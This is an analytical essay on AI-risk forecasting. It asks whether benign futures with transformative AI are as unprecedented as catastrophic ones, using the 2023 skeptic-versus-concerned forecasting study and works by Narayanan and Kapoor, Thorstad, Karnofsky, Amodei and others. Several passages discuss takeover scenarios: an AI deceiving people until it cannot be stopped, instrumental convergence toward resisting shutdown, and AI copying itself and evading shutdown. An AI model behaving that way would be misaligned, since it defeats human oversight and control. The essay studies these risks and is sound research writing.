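# Are Good Futures with Transformative AI as Unprecedented as Catastrophic Ones?

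## What is being compared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In most arguments about its risks, the term means machines that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers think such machines would quite likely kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others think this is very unlikely, often because nothing like it has ever happened.

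Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues noticed a problem with that reason in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024. The people they studied, worried and unworried alike, agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. It could be that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, or that this species will go on living alongside machines smarter than it is, since neither has happened before.

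A weirdness discount lowers the probability of a claim because the claim is strange or lacks a precedent. Whether such a discount can favour the safe outcome depends a good deal on what "the safe outcome" means, and people on both sides are often vague about that.

### The 2023 study

The question about extraordinary claims came out of an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics", who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers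 expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of these concerned participants.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts changed very little. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%, still below the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI risk that spring.

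Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments more or less as the other side stated them. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the two medians represent opposing ends of a debate and can't be used to estimate how common either view is. No one has a track record on questions like this, either. Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. For *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, so the results give no obvious reason to trust one group over the other.

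The forecasts also concern a very narrow event, since the study defines "existential catastrophe" as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million consecutive years, starting before 2100. One skeptic calculated that the economic threshold alone implied the death of about 85% of the people now living. All humans choosing to become digital beings would not count as an existential catastrophe.

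This definition excludes many terrible futures. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic's answer rose to 1%, roughly ten times the figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned answer was 32%. The definition also excludes futures in which AI takes permanent control but keeps people alive. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that do not kill everyone immediately, so the lower number does not reflect a much more hopeful view of the future. The expert panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a looser definition, the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, which also excludes a loss of control in which few people die.

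The wider notion of catastrophe is the useful one for comparing safe and unsafe outcomes. A catastrophic future is one in which transformative AI exists and humanity either dies out or permanently loses control of its own fate. The study's figures of 0.12% and 20% cover only some of these outcomes.

### Three outcomes

The argument over extraordinary claims involves three possible futures, although it sounds like a choice between survival and extinction. In the first, transformative AI does not arrive, at least within the period in question. In the second, it arrives, and humanity survives and keeps real control over its own future. In the third, it arrives and the catastrophic future follows. From here on, "benign future" means the second of these, which is a low bar because people could control their future and still manage it badly.

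"Things will carry on much as they are now" describes the first outcome, the world without transformative AI, almost by definition. If machines do nearly all cognitive work better than people do, and the change is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, then work, science, war and government will all run differently, however well things turn out. So when someone compares "AI kills everybody" with "life goes on" and finds the first bizarre and the second ordinary, the second seems ordinary largely because it leaves out transformative AI.

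The long record of human survival has the same limitation, because all of it comes from a world in which humans were the most capable thinkers. It may be decent evidence that drastic change is rare, and so that transformative AI will take longer than enthusiasts expect. But it is evidence about a benign future with such AI only if whatever helped humans survive in the past would still work alongside smarter machines, an assumption that needs its own argument.

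The skeptics in the study mostly expected "powerful AI" to be developed by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. In a side survey, participants divided their probabilities among a list of outcomes for 2100. The median skeptic gave a 10% probability to nobody developing powerful AI, and the median concerned participant gave 12%.

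One item on the list is hard to classify. In this scenario, powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The median skeptic gave it about a 20% chance. It belongs with the first outcome, because AI that isn't widely deployed wouldn't transform the world. But if people agreed not to deploy it and kept to that agreement for decades despite strong temptation, they would be exercising a kind of control over powerful machines that also has no real precedent.

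### Conditioning, odds and base rates

A fair comparison of the benign future with the catastrophic one has to assume transformative AI in both. Estimating how likely something is on the assumption that something else is true is called conditioning. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has a meeting at four o'clock. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she gets out by half past five and, if she does, a 50% chance that she leaves work on time. The 50% is a conditional probability because it applies only to afternoons when she gets out of the meeting by half past five. The chance that both happen is 5%, so her overall chance of leaving on time must be at least 5%, and a forecaster who puts it at 1% has made a mistake. Forecasters can make this kind of mistake without noticing, although only six of the study's 647 sets of forecasts still contained it after the researchers asked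 for corrections.

Odds compare two outcomes by dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other. If the meeting ends by half past five, Alice is as likely to leave on time as to stay late, so the odds of her leaving on time are 1 to 1. If her chance of leaving on time were 80% instead, the odds would be 4 to 1. Learning that the meeting will probably overrun doesn't by itself change these odds, because they apply only if it ends by half past five.

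The conditional odds for AI have the same form:

P(benign future, assuming transformative AI) ÷ P(catastrophic future, assuming transformative AI)

Doubt about whether transformative AI will ever arrive plays the part of the overrunning meeting, and by itself it leaves this ratio alone.

Ideally, a number like Alice's 50% comes from her diary. Suppose the diary covers 200 afternoons with no late meeting, and she left on time on 180 of them. It also covers ten afternoons when a four o'clock meeting finished by half past five, and she left on time on five of those. An outcome's base rate is how often it has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The diary gives two base rates, 90% and 50%. The 90% is based on twenty times as many cases, but it is the wrong one to use because none of those afternoons had a late meeting. Forecasting life with transformative AI from centuries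 of life without it is the same kind of mistake.

Now suppose Alice has never had a late meeting before. The forecaster has to use other cases, perhaps her colleagues' late meetings or afternoons when a long phone call held her up. These classes may give quite different rates, and the choice between them can affect the forecast more than the counting that follows. Forecasters of transformative AI have the same problem. Participants in the study tried comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the arrival of *Homo sapiens* and the panic over the Y2K computer bug, which suggest very different outcomes.

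### What "weird" can mean

People who call a prediction weird may mean that it has no precedent, that the evidence makes it improbable, or that they find it hard to imagine. These often go together, so they are easy to confuse, but they are not equally good reasons to discount the prediction.

The maxim about extraordinary claims has long involved the same confusion. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces its popularity to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who used it in a 1979 book without defining "extraordinary". The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had been more precise in 1812, using the example of an urn that holds a million balls, all white except for one black one. A report that somebody drew the black ball is extraordinary because, given what is known about the urn, the chance of drawing it was one in a million. Such a report is improbable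 on the evidence and should be given a low probability. But Deming points out that outside textbooks, nobody knows the full set of possibilities the way Laplace knew the contents of his urn.

The philosopher David Hume, writing against miracles in 1748, appealed to experience instead. If someone says that a piece of lead hung in the air when released, we have to weigh the report against all the times people have watched lead fall. Deming thinks the maxim properly means that a claim is extraordinary when a mass of closely matching observations contradicts it, not when it is merely new. Millions of falling stones, for example, were poor evidence that the first aeroplane wouldn't fly, because stones have no engines or wings.

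Neither claim about AI is extraordinary by that test. Nobody has seen people live alongside machines smarter than themselves or be destroyed by them, so there is no large body of matching observations on either side.

Deming's test is too strict, however, because it requires the earlier cases to be identical in every respect. Changing a single detail of an experiment would then cancel all the previous failures, and an inventor of perpetual motion machines could dismiss centuries of failed attempts by adding another wheel. Old cases are surely evidence about new ones to the degree that they share whatever produced the result. One could still argue that an AI catastrophe, or lasting human control, resembles things that have regularly failed to happen. But the discount would then be justified by that resemblance rather than by newness, and the resemblance would need defending case by case.

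As a small example, participants in the study estimated in 2023 the chance that by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, including the unsolved Hilbert problems and the Millennium Prize problems. No AI had done anything of the kind. The median estimate was 10% among concerned participants and 20% among skeptics. Neither figure is close to zero, so the typical forecaster in each group did not dismiss the feat merely because it was new. The skeptics gave it a higher chance than the concerned group did, although their median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which would also be unprecedented, was a fraction of one per cent.

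Difficulty in imagining something is an even weaker reason to doubt it. Deming gives the example of a person who has always lived in the tropics and hears for the first time that water can turn solid. The claim sounds like a violation of the laws of nature because of where the person has lived. In the discussion *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Mary Murphy makes the related point that a scientific claim looks extraordinary only against a background of ordinary ones, and that this background depends partly on who has been doing the research. Failing to imagine an outcome can be informative if a well-informed person has tried hard to explain how it might happen and every attempt has conflicted with a known fact, but the evidence is then those facts. Good outcomes can be hard to imagine too. Few people could describe in any detail how humans would supervise machines much cleverer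 than themselves in 2150.

So only improbability on the evidence directly justifies a discount. A missing precedent instead removes the base rate that a forecaster would normally start from. That is a reason to hold any estimate less firmly, and the estimate may need to go up as easily as down. A forecaster who had settled on 0.12%, for example, has far more room to revise upward than downward.

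## The view that catastrophe is the extraordinary claim

The skeptics in the 2023 study thought an AI catastrophe this century was very unlikely, and its novelty was only part of their reason. They also relied on general beliefs about the world, such as that new machines spread slowly and that people react to threats. In their view, extinction would require a long run of things that have never happened, while a benign future would mostly be a continuation of familiar ones.

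Some of their reasons make it less likely that transformative AI arrives, and others make catastrophe less likely if it does. The overall probability is the product of the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(transformative AI) × P(catastrophe, assuming transformative AI)

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving and thinks catastrophe would then be as likely as not. Another gives it a 90% chance and puts the chance of catastrophe, if it arrives, at just over 1%. Both end up with a 1% chance of catastrophe overall. But assuming transformative AI arrives, the first thinks a benign future and catastrophe are equally likely, while the second thinks a benign future is about 90 times as likely. So doubt that transformative AI will arrive can justify a low forecast of catastrophe without making catastrophe any more extraordinary than a benign future with transformative AI.

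### Slow change

The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Blake (the study's alias for one of them) pointed out that old technologies have often outlasted predictions of their disappearance because users were attached to them or still found them useful. Another skeptic, James, said that the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd century or later, since the machines that could pose it would take a long time to build, and then more time to go wrong and kill everyone. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, the median skeptic said 2% and the median concerned participant said 43%. The highest answer among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the other group.

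This seems to conflict with the 90% chance that the median skeptic gave to powerful AI by 2100. Part of the explanation is that an AI could beat people in 95% of economically relevant domains while people remained better at a long tail of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skill may also lag behind. The skeptics mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers have found abstract reasoning easier to automate than the movement and perception of a small child. The median skeptic therefore didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". The concerned group's median was 2045.

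Most of this is doubt about arrival, and much of it is doubt about the date. People can expect a catastrophe later without thinking it bizarre. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, namely extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of them would happen, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, with a median of 35%, while the skeptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. (Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

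Slow change could also make catastrophe less likely once transformative AI exists, because people would have had years to find the faults in weaker systems. The best reply is that the pace may not stay slow. Several concerned participants argued that AI would speed up AI research, since machines that match human researchers could work faster and more cheaply. The superforecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress at least once. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035. The domain experts expected it in 2030, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This error is better evidence against slow progress in capability than against slow adoption, because solving olympiad problems is very different from reorganising a hospital.

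### What extinction would take

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The AI has to be extremely capable, it has to pursue a goal that leads to our deaths, people have to fail to stop it, and it then has to succeed in killing us. Multiplying the probabilities of such steps can mislead, but the skeptics also had an argument for doubting each step.

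The skeptics thought that an AI might have any of an enormous range of goals, few of which call for killing everybody. Blake observed that even people who hate cockroaches don't try to kill every one on Earth. Gus gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction and suspected that other skeptics would find this high. Kim noted that a weak AI might need to get rid of us but would probably fail, while one strong enough to succeed would have little to fear from us and so less reason to try.

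On means, the skeptics stressed how widely people are scattered. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian territorial capital of nearly 10,000 people, reachable only by air or sea. Ike calculated that Papua New Guinea alone has more than seven million rural people, most of whom live by subsistence.

Concerned participants replied that an AI could drive humans extinct without intending to, by using up land, energy and materials for some other purpose, much as people have done to many species, a comparison Ike also made. One of them, Pascal, asked whether it would matter if an AI could cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, a skeptic who had argued that extermination would demand "maximum persistent effort", agreed that it would, and Claire was inclined to agree. A skeptic who expects only moderately capable AI can therefore still rely on the argument from difficulty, but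 the argument weakens as AI becomes more powerful.

These arguments are the right kind for this view because they apply after transformative AI has arrived. But they lower the chance of extinction far more than the chance of a catastrophic future. If people in Iqaluit survived for centuries under machines they could not influence, humanity would still have lost control of its fate. Flint thought AI was much more likely to subjugate people than to exterminate them.

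### People respond to danger

The skeptics complained that the concerned group paid too much attention to the technology and too little to the people around it. James compared humanity to an immune system that would respond to a harmful AI with countermeasures, including other AIs that search for dangerous ones. Kim expected governments to care more as AI grew more powerful. James also described a "warning paradox", in which his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' high forecasts made it more likely that somebody would solve the problem.

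This argument does bear directly on the conditional odds, and three concerned participants had lowered their forecasts for much the same reason. It also implies that a benign future wouldn't need to be a fluke, because if people keep correcting course, not everything has to go right the first time.

But the response has to come while it can still work. Riley, from the concerned group, said that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and cited nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers that governments had recognised but still handled badly. A company might also accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in exchange for a much larger chance of great wealth. The harder problem is an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Dean, a skeptic, answered that systems below superhuman level would be poor at deceiving people, and that deception would make a system perform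 worse. That may be true of early systems, but it is less reassuring about machines that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, since deceiving someone is cognitive work too. The immune system is therefore a good reason to expect fewer disasters on the way to transformative AI, but a weaker reason to expect lasting control afterwards.

### Theories and a complex world

A general distrust of theory lay behind these arguments. Blake thought that a scenario could look reasonable at every step and still bear little relation to what happened. Skeptics often applied this reasoning to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. They accepted that it was possible but wanted to see it in real systems before calling it likely.

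The skeptics did say what evidence would change their forecasts. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, but would raise the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. So their doubt rested at least partly on a lack of evidence, and the right evidence would reduce it considerably.

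Distrust of long theoretical arguments lowers confidence in predictions of transformative AI and of catastrophe, but it should also lower confidence in predictions that things will go well. Wesley, a concerned participant, pressed Blake on this during a video call. Blake conceded that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, but still gave existential catastrophe by 2100 about one chance in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a million possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those possibilities.

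Wesley added that randomly rearranging the atoms of the universe would mostly produce gas. This overstates the case, because the future starts from a world full of people who are trying to stay alive. But the question is a good one, because complexity makes outcomes hard to predict without making them good. The economist Tyler Cowen takes that uncertainty as a reason for agnosticism. If Blake thinks most unforeseen futures are safe, something has to make them safe. The obvious candidate is the way people respond to danger, in which case the forecast is only as strong as the argument that people will respond well enough.

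Blake also justified the low number by comparing a prediction of extinction by 2100 to a prediction that a car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Elsewhere Blake put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4%. The short time window seems to explain much of the one-in-a-thousand figure, and it has little to do with whether humans would stay in control once such machines existed.

### The futures skeptics expect

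The skeptics also described what they expected instead of extinction. One possibility was that AI would remain a tool and affect the world roughly as the internet did. This would require very little that is new, because people have always used tools that beat them at particular jobs. But Vincent, a concerned participant, expected strong incentives to build systems that act on their own with less supervision.

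In another of their futures, AI acts by itself, but it either shares human values or is kept in check by human institutions and other AIs. This seems less strange than extinction because powerful parties already restrain each other through laws, markets and armies. Stella, from the concerned group, gave the idea some support, arguing that if AI progresses smoothly, many systems of similar strength may have reason to preserve the existing social order, and a single rogue system would struggle to overcome them. It is less clear whether that order would leave people in charge, because an arrangement among machines could be very stable without benefiting humans.

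Some skeptics expected people and AI to develop together and gradually merge. No single step has to be dramatic, so this is easier to accept than sudden extinction, although the result might be stranger than any other future on the list. It would count as benign only if the people involved kept real control over what they became.

The remaining possibilities support the view less. One is that people build powerful AI but don't deploy it widely, which counts as a world without transformative AI. This is still less strange than extinction, since expensive technologies often go unused. Skeptics also thought that AI might cause civilisation to collapse through war or economic disaster, after which humanity would recover and either control AI or do without it. Few people would call this outcome safe, but the skeptics found it easier to believe than extinction because killing many people is much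 easier than killing all of them.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the case for expecting human control into a complete worldview. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". In calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

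Their argument for slow change is more detailed than the forecasters'. They separate the invention of AI methods, the making of useful products, and the spread of those products through society, each of which has its own speed limits. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

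Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control partly because AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it. Companies, regulators and users can all intervene at that point, however fast the underlying models improve. They also split intelligence into capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). A system can be very good at a task without the means to change much in the world, and people decide which means to give it. They expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI, using methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. In their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they went further and wrote that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard even without alignment (giving it goals that match human ones).

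They reject superintelligence more thoroughly than the forecasters do. The original essay calls it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and the guide adds that under some definitions it is impossible rather than incoherent. They argue that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people become more capable by mastering tools, including AI. A contest between people and AI is therefore a contest between people who have AI and AI alone. They think human limits matter as much as they do in chess for few real tasks, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't expect self-improving AI to change this, because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI itself, in the need for real-world experiments and the pace of institutions.

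Whether Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that transformative AI will arrive depends on what counts as transformative. They compare AI with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, so they seem to accept change on that scale, spread over decades, but they reject the prospect of AI that leaves people behind at nearly all cognitive work. Their argument that AI will be easy to control relies on that rejection, which the guide lists among the premises a reader has to accept first. The argument is therefore about machines that people, with help from their tools, can still keep up with. Some of it may carry over to stronger machines, which would also need laboratories, money and permission. But anyone who assumes such machines exist has already rejected one of its premises. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

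AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges the view on this point. The forecasting group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. This reply works only if better design can get around obstacles outside the machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it can. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word even for gradual progress if it leads over a few decades to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Even if transformative AI arrives slowly, any reasons for expecting people to control it must apply to the transformative systems themselves.

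*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people read the essay, but it isn't a reason to think it false. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their case into a book for publication in 2027.

### Thorstad's doubts about superintelligence

The philosopher David Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence for the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argues that this claim assumes implausible rates of growth, and that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't given enough evidence for it.

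One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another reason is that if AI makes one part of research very fast, the slower parts, such as building hardware or running experiments, will limit overall progress. Physical limits on chips may also stop growth. Finally, extra computing power may add less and less intelligence, as it has in tasks such as chess and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing have produced much steadier gains in performance.

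The natural reply is that AI would supply the extra researchers. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the speed at which it does research. If the next doubling requires one and a half times as much work, it takes three quarters as long as the last one and growth accelerates. If it requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long and growth slows. So harder ideas don't by themselves rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the AI's research speed, which is an empirical question on which Thorstad's opponents also need evidence.

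Even if Thorstad is right, AI could still be transformative. Very large numbers of machines somewhat better than people at nearly all cognitive work would qualify, without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than anyone. His argument does imply that catastrophes in which one system suddenly leaps ahead of everyone else are less likely in such a world. But he argues mainly against the arrival of superintelligence, and his argument gives no reason to think that people could control a superintelligence if one did arrive. A reader could accept the whole argument, give superintelligence a 2% chance, and still think that catastrophe would be as likely as not if it arrived.

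## The view that both outcomes are equally strange

The skeptics wanted special evidence for catastrophe because it would be unlike anything in history. That reason favours a benign future only if the benign future would be less strange. Some people think it wouldn't be, because any future with transformative AI would be unlike anything in history.

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, is the best-known essay along these lines, though its subject is much broader than AI safety. Karnofsky argued that every view of where humanity is heading has bizarre implications, including the views that sound cautious. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 study.

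### Three views of the galaxy

Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause an explosion in productivity before 2100. Humanity, or its digital descendants, could then send out spacecraft to mine other planets and build settlements that could last billions of years. Filling the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he expects the real figure to be much lower. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so people alive now would be at the very start of a comparatively short period in which the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to largely populated. He finds this hard to believe too, and writes that its strangeness kept him skeptical for years.

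In the view he calls "conservative", the expansion still happens, but later than he expects. Perhaps AI has deeper limits than he thinks, and the expansion is 500 or even 100,000 years away, with civilisations rising and falling in between. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the gap between this century and 100,000 years from now is narrower than a pixel. Someone who holds this view has less reason to hurry, but still believes that people today live at an extraordinary moment.

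On the "skeptical" view, the expansion never happens. Settling other planets may be impossible, nobody may want to do it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Aliens may get there before us or already be hiding nearby. Karnofsky thinks the combined probability of these possibilities is more than 50%. But he would find it wild to be nearly certain that one of them is true, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of distant generations or the behaviour of aliens.

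Karnofsky can imagine worlds in which we could hold an ordinary view of humanity's future, such as one where the galaxy was already full of life or one where space travel and computers had never looked possible. In our world, expansion into space looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that the least likely steps towards a galactic civilisation are behind us. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind a good deal, since whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

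Karnofsky's view allows for both benign and catastrophic futures, and his argument doesn't compare the two. He points out that an AI that destroyed humanity could itself spread through the galaxy, and he counts that outcome as being in the spirit of his view. He also declines to say whether expansion would be good.

His kind of wildness is also unusual because it depends on people alive today being among the first of an enormous number. If that is a reason for doubt, it may count more against a long and populous human future than against extinction, since people who live shortly before their species dies out are not unusually early members of it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's place in history is evidence about humanity's future at all, so it would be unwise to rely on this point to argue for or against a long future.

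The part that carries over to AI is the habit of asking what the sober-sounding alternative would involve. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, summarised Karnofsky's point as being that a boring future seems coherent only until someone inspects it closely. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* applies this to AI, arguing that every consistent view about AI and technological progress has at least one wild implication, so the views that sound normal tend to be vague.

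This seems too strong as a claim about every view of the future. A world in which AI progress stalls for 50 years is easy to describe and wouldn't be very strange. But that world has no transformative AI, so it doesn't show how strange good futures with such AI would be.

### What the benign future contains

People who hope for a benign future have been fairly open about how strange it would be. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of the AI's arrival. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and cure most mental illness. Cancer deaths might fall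 by 95% or more, and the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. In what he called a dream scenario, poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year.

Amodei defended some of this as a continuation of the past. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the 20th century, so he argued that another doubling would be on trend. This is a fair argument about the size of the change, but the earlier rise took a century and came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, whereas he imagined a few years of progress against ageing itself.

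The economy he described is stranger than the medicine. He expected AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that the present economy would stop making sense. He raised the possibility of a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give resources to humans based on what the systems judged worth rewarding, using principles ultimately derived from human values. He admitted that this might sound crazy, but replied that civilisation had already moved from hunting to farming to industry. However, people made the decisions in all of those economies.

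Amodei called the vision "extremely radical" and expected many readers to find it absurd. The essay describes what might happen if everything went right, and it sets aside AI that doesn't share human aims as part of the risks. It is therefore good evidence about what a benign future might contain, but almost no evidence about how likely that future is. Amodei published a sequel about the risks in January 2026 and, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, still insisted he was optimistic that humans would get through.

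Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a more soothing account in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the same essay he described robots that run entire supply chains to build more robots, a decade of research done in a month, the loss of whole classes of jobs, and people who connect their brains to computers. Altman expected all this to feel manageable because exponential progress looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, and because wonders soon become routine.

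Someone in 2020 might have laughed at an accurate description of the AI of 2025, which is a good reason to distrust the feeling of strangeness. But people can also get used to losing influence a little at a time, so a change can feel manageable even when nobody is controlling it. Altman's own plan begins with solving the alignment problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the reassuring tone of Altman's essay and answered that things will clearly not be fine by default.

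More recent accounts focus on who would be in charge. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argued that avoiding an apocalypse isn't enough and that society has to decide which transformations it wants. He hoped to do this with the humility that the 20th century ought to have taught utopians. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) was much less hopeful. A developer at a leading AI company told her that the permanent rule of a hopefully benevolent AI was the only future he could see after superintelligence, and that it was still better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes.

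By the definitions used here, that outcome is catastrophic even if people were comfortable. People who disagree about whether to call it a success or a disaster may still agree about what will happen. Reclassifying it could change the conditional odds more than lowering the probability of any outcome for being strange.

*Possible Futures*, by the software developer Fernando Borretti (2026), maps the possibilities as a branching tree that begins with whether superintelligence arrives. If it does, there are six endings. In two, people fail to give the AI their values, and it either kills everyone ("Classic Doom") or is survivable ("Orion's Arm"). In a third, a "Singleton" follows an impersonal system of values. In the other three, AI does what its operators intend. One such AI leads to a world state, a few lead to a concentration of power, and many lead to "MAD World". The ending that sounds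 most like the present is "Enduring Complementarity", in which people keep their jobs because neither superintelligence nor full automation arrives.

### How the discount cancels

A benign future and a catastrophic one both require transformative AI, so doubt that such AI will arrive counts against both equally. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. If it does arrive, the forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and, leaving mixed cases aside, a benign future the other 80%. The overall probabilities are then 50% for no transformative AI, 40% for a benign future and 10% for a catastrophic one.

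Now suppose the forecaster decides that transformative AI belongs in science fiction, and cuts the odds of its arrival tenfold, from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10. The probability of arrival drops to about 9%. The overall probability of catastrophe drops from 10% to just under 2%, which looks like a win for the skeptics. But the probability of a benign future drops as well, from 40% to about 7%, and it is still four times as likely as catastrophe. Writing T for the arrival of transformative AI:

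P(benign) ÷ P(catastrophic) = (P(T) × 0.8) ÷ (P(T) × 0.2) = 4

P(T) appears above and below the line, so it cancels, and any value other than zero gives the same answer.

If the forecaster instead applies the tenfold cut only to catastrophe, the odds of a benign future rise from 4:1 to 40:1, and the risk of catastrophe, assuming transformative AI, falls from 20% to 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. People can make this one-sided cut without meaning to when they compare an AI catastrophe with everyday life.

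Of course, a benign future and a catastrophic one may each be strange in ways that have nothing to do with the arrival of AI. Suppose the forecaster divides the probability of the benign future by 3 and that of the catastrophic future by 5. The 80 and 20 become about 26.7 and 4, so the odds are now 6.7 to 1 and the conditional risk is about 13%. Discounts of 30 and 50 would give the same answer, because only their ratio matters:

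new odds = old odds × (discount on catastrophe ÷ discount on the benign future)

The table gives the full results for the same forecaster. Each discount divides the probability of one or more outcomes, and the forecaster then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Discount | No transformative AI | Benign | Catastrophic | Benign to catastrophic | Risk assuming transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
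| None | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 10 on arrival | 90.9% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 10 on catastrophe only | 54.9% | 44.0% | 1.1% | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
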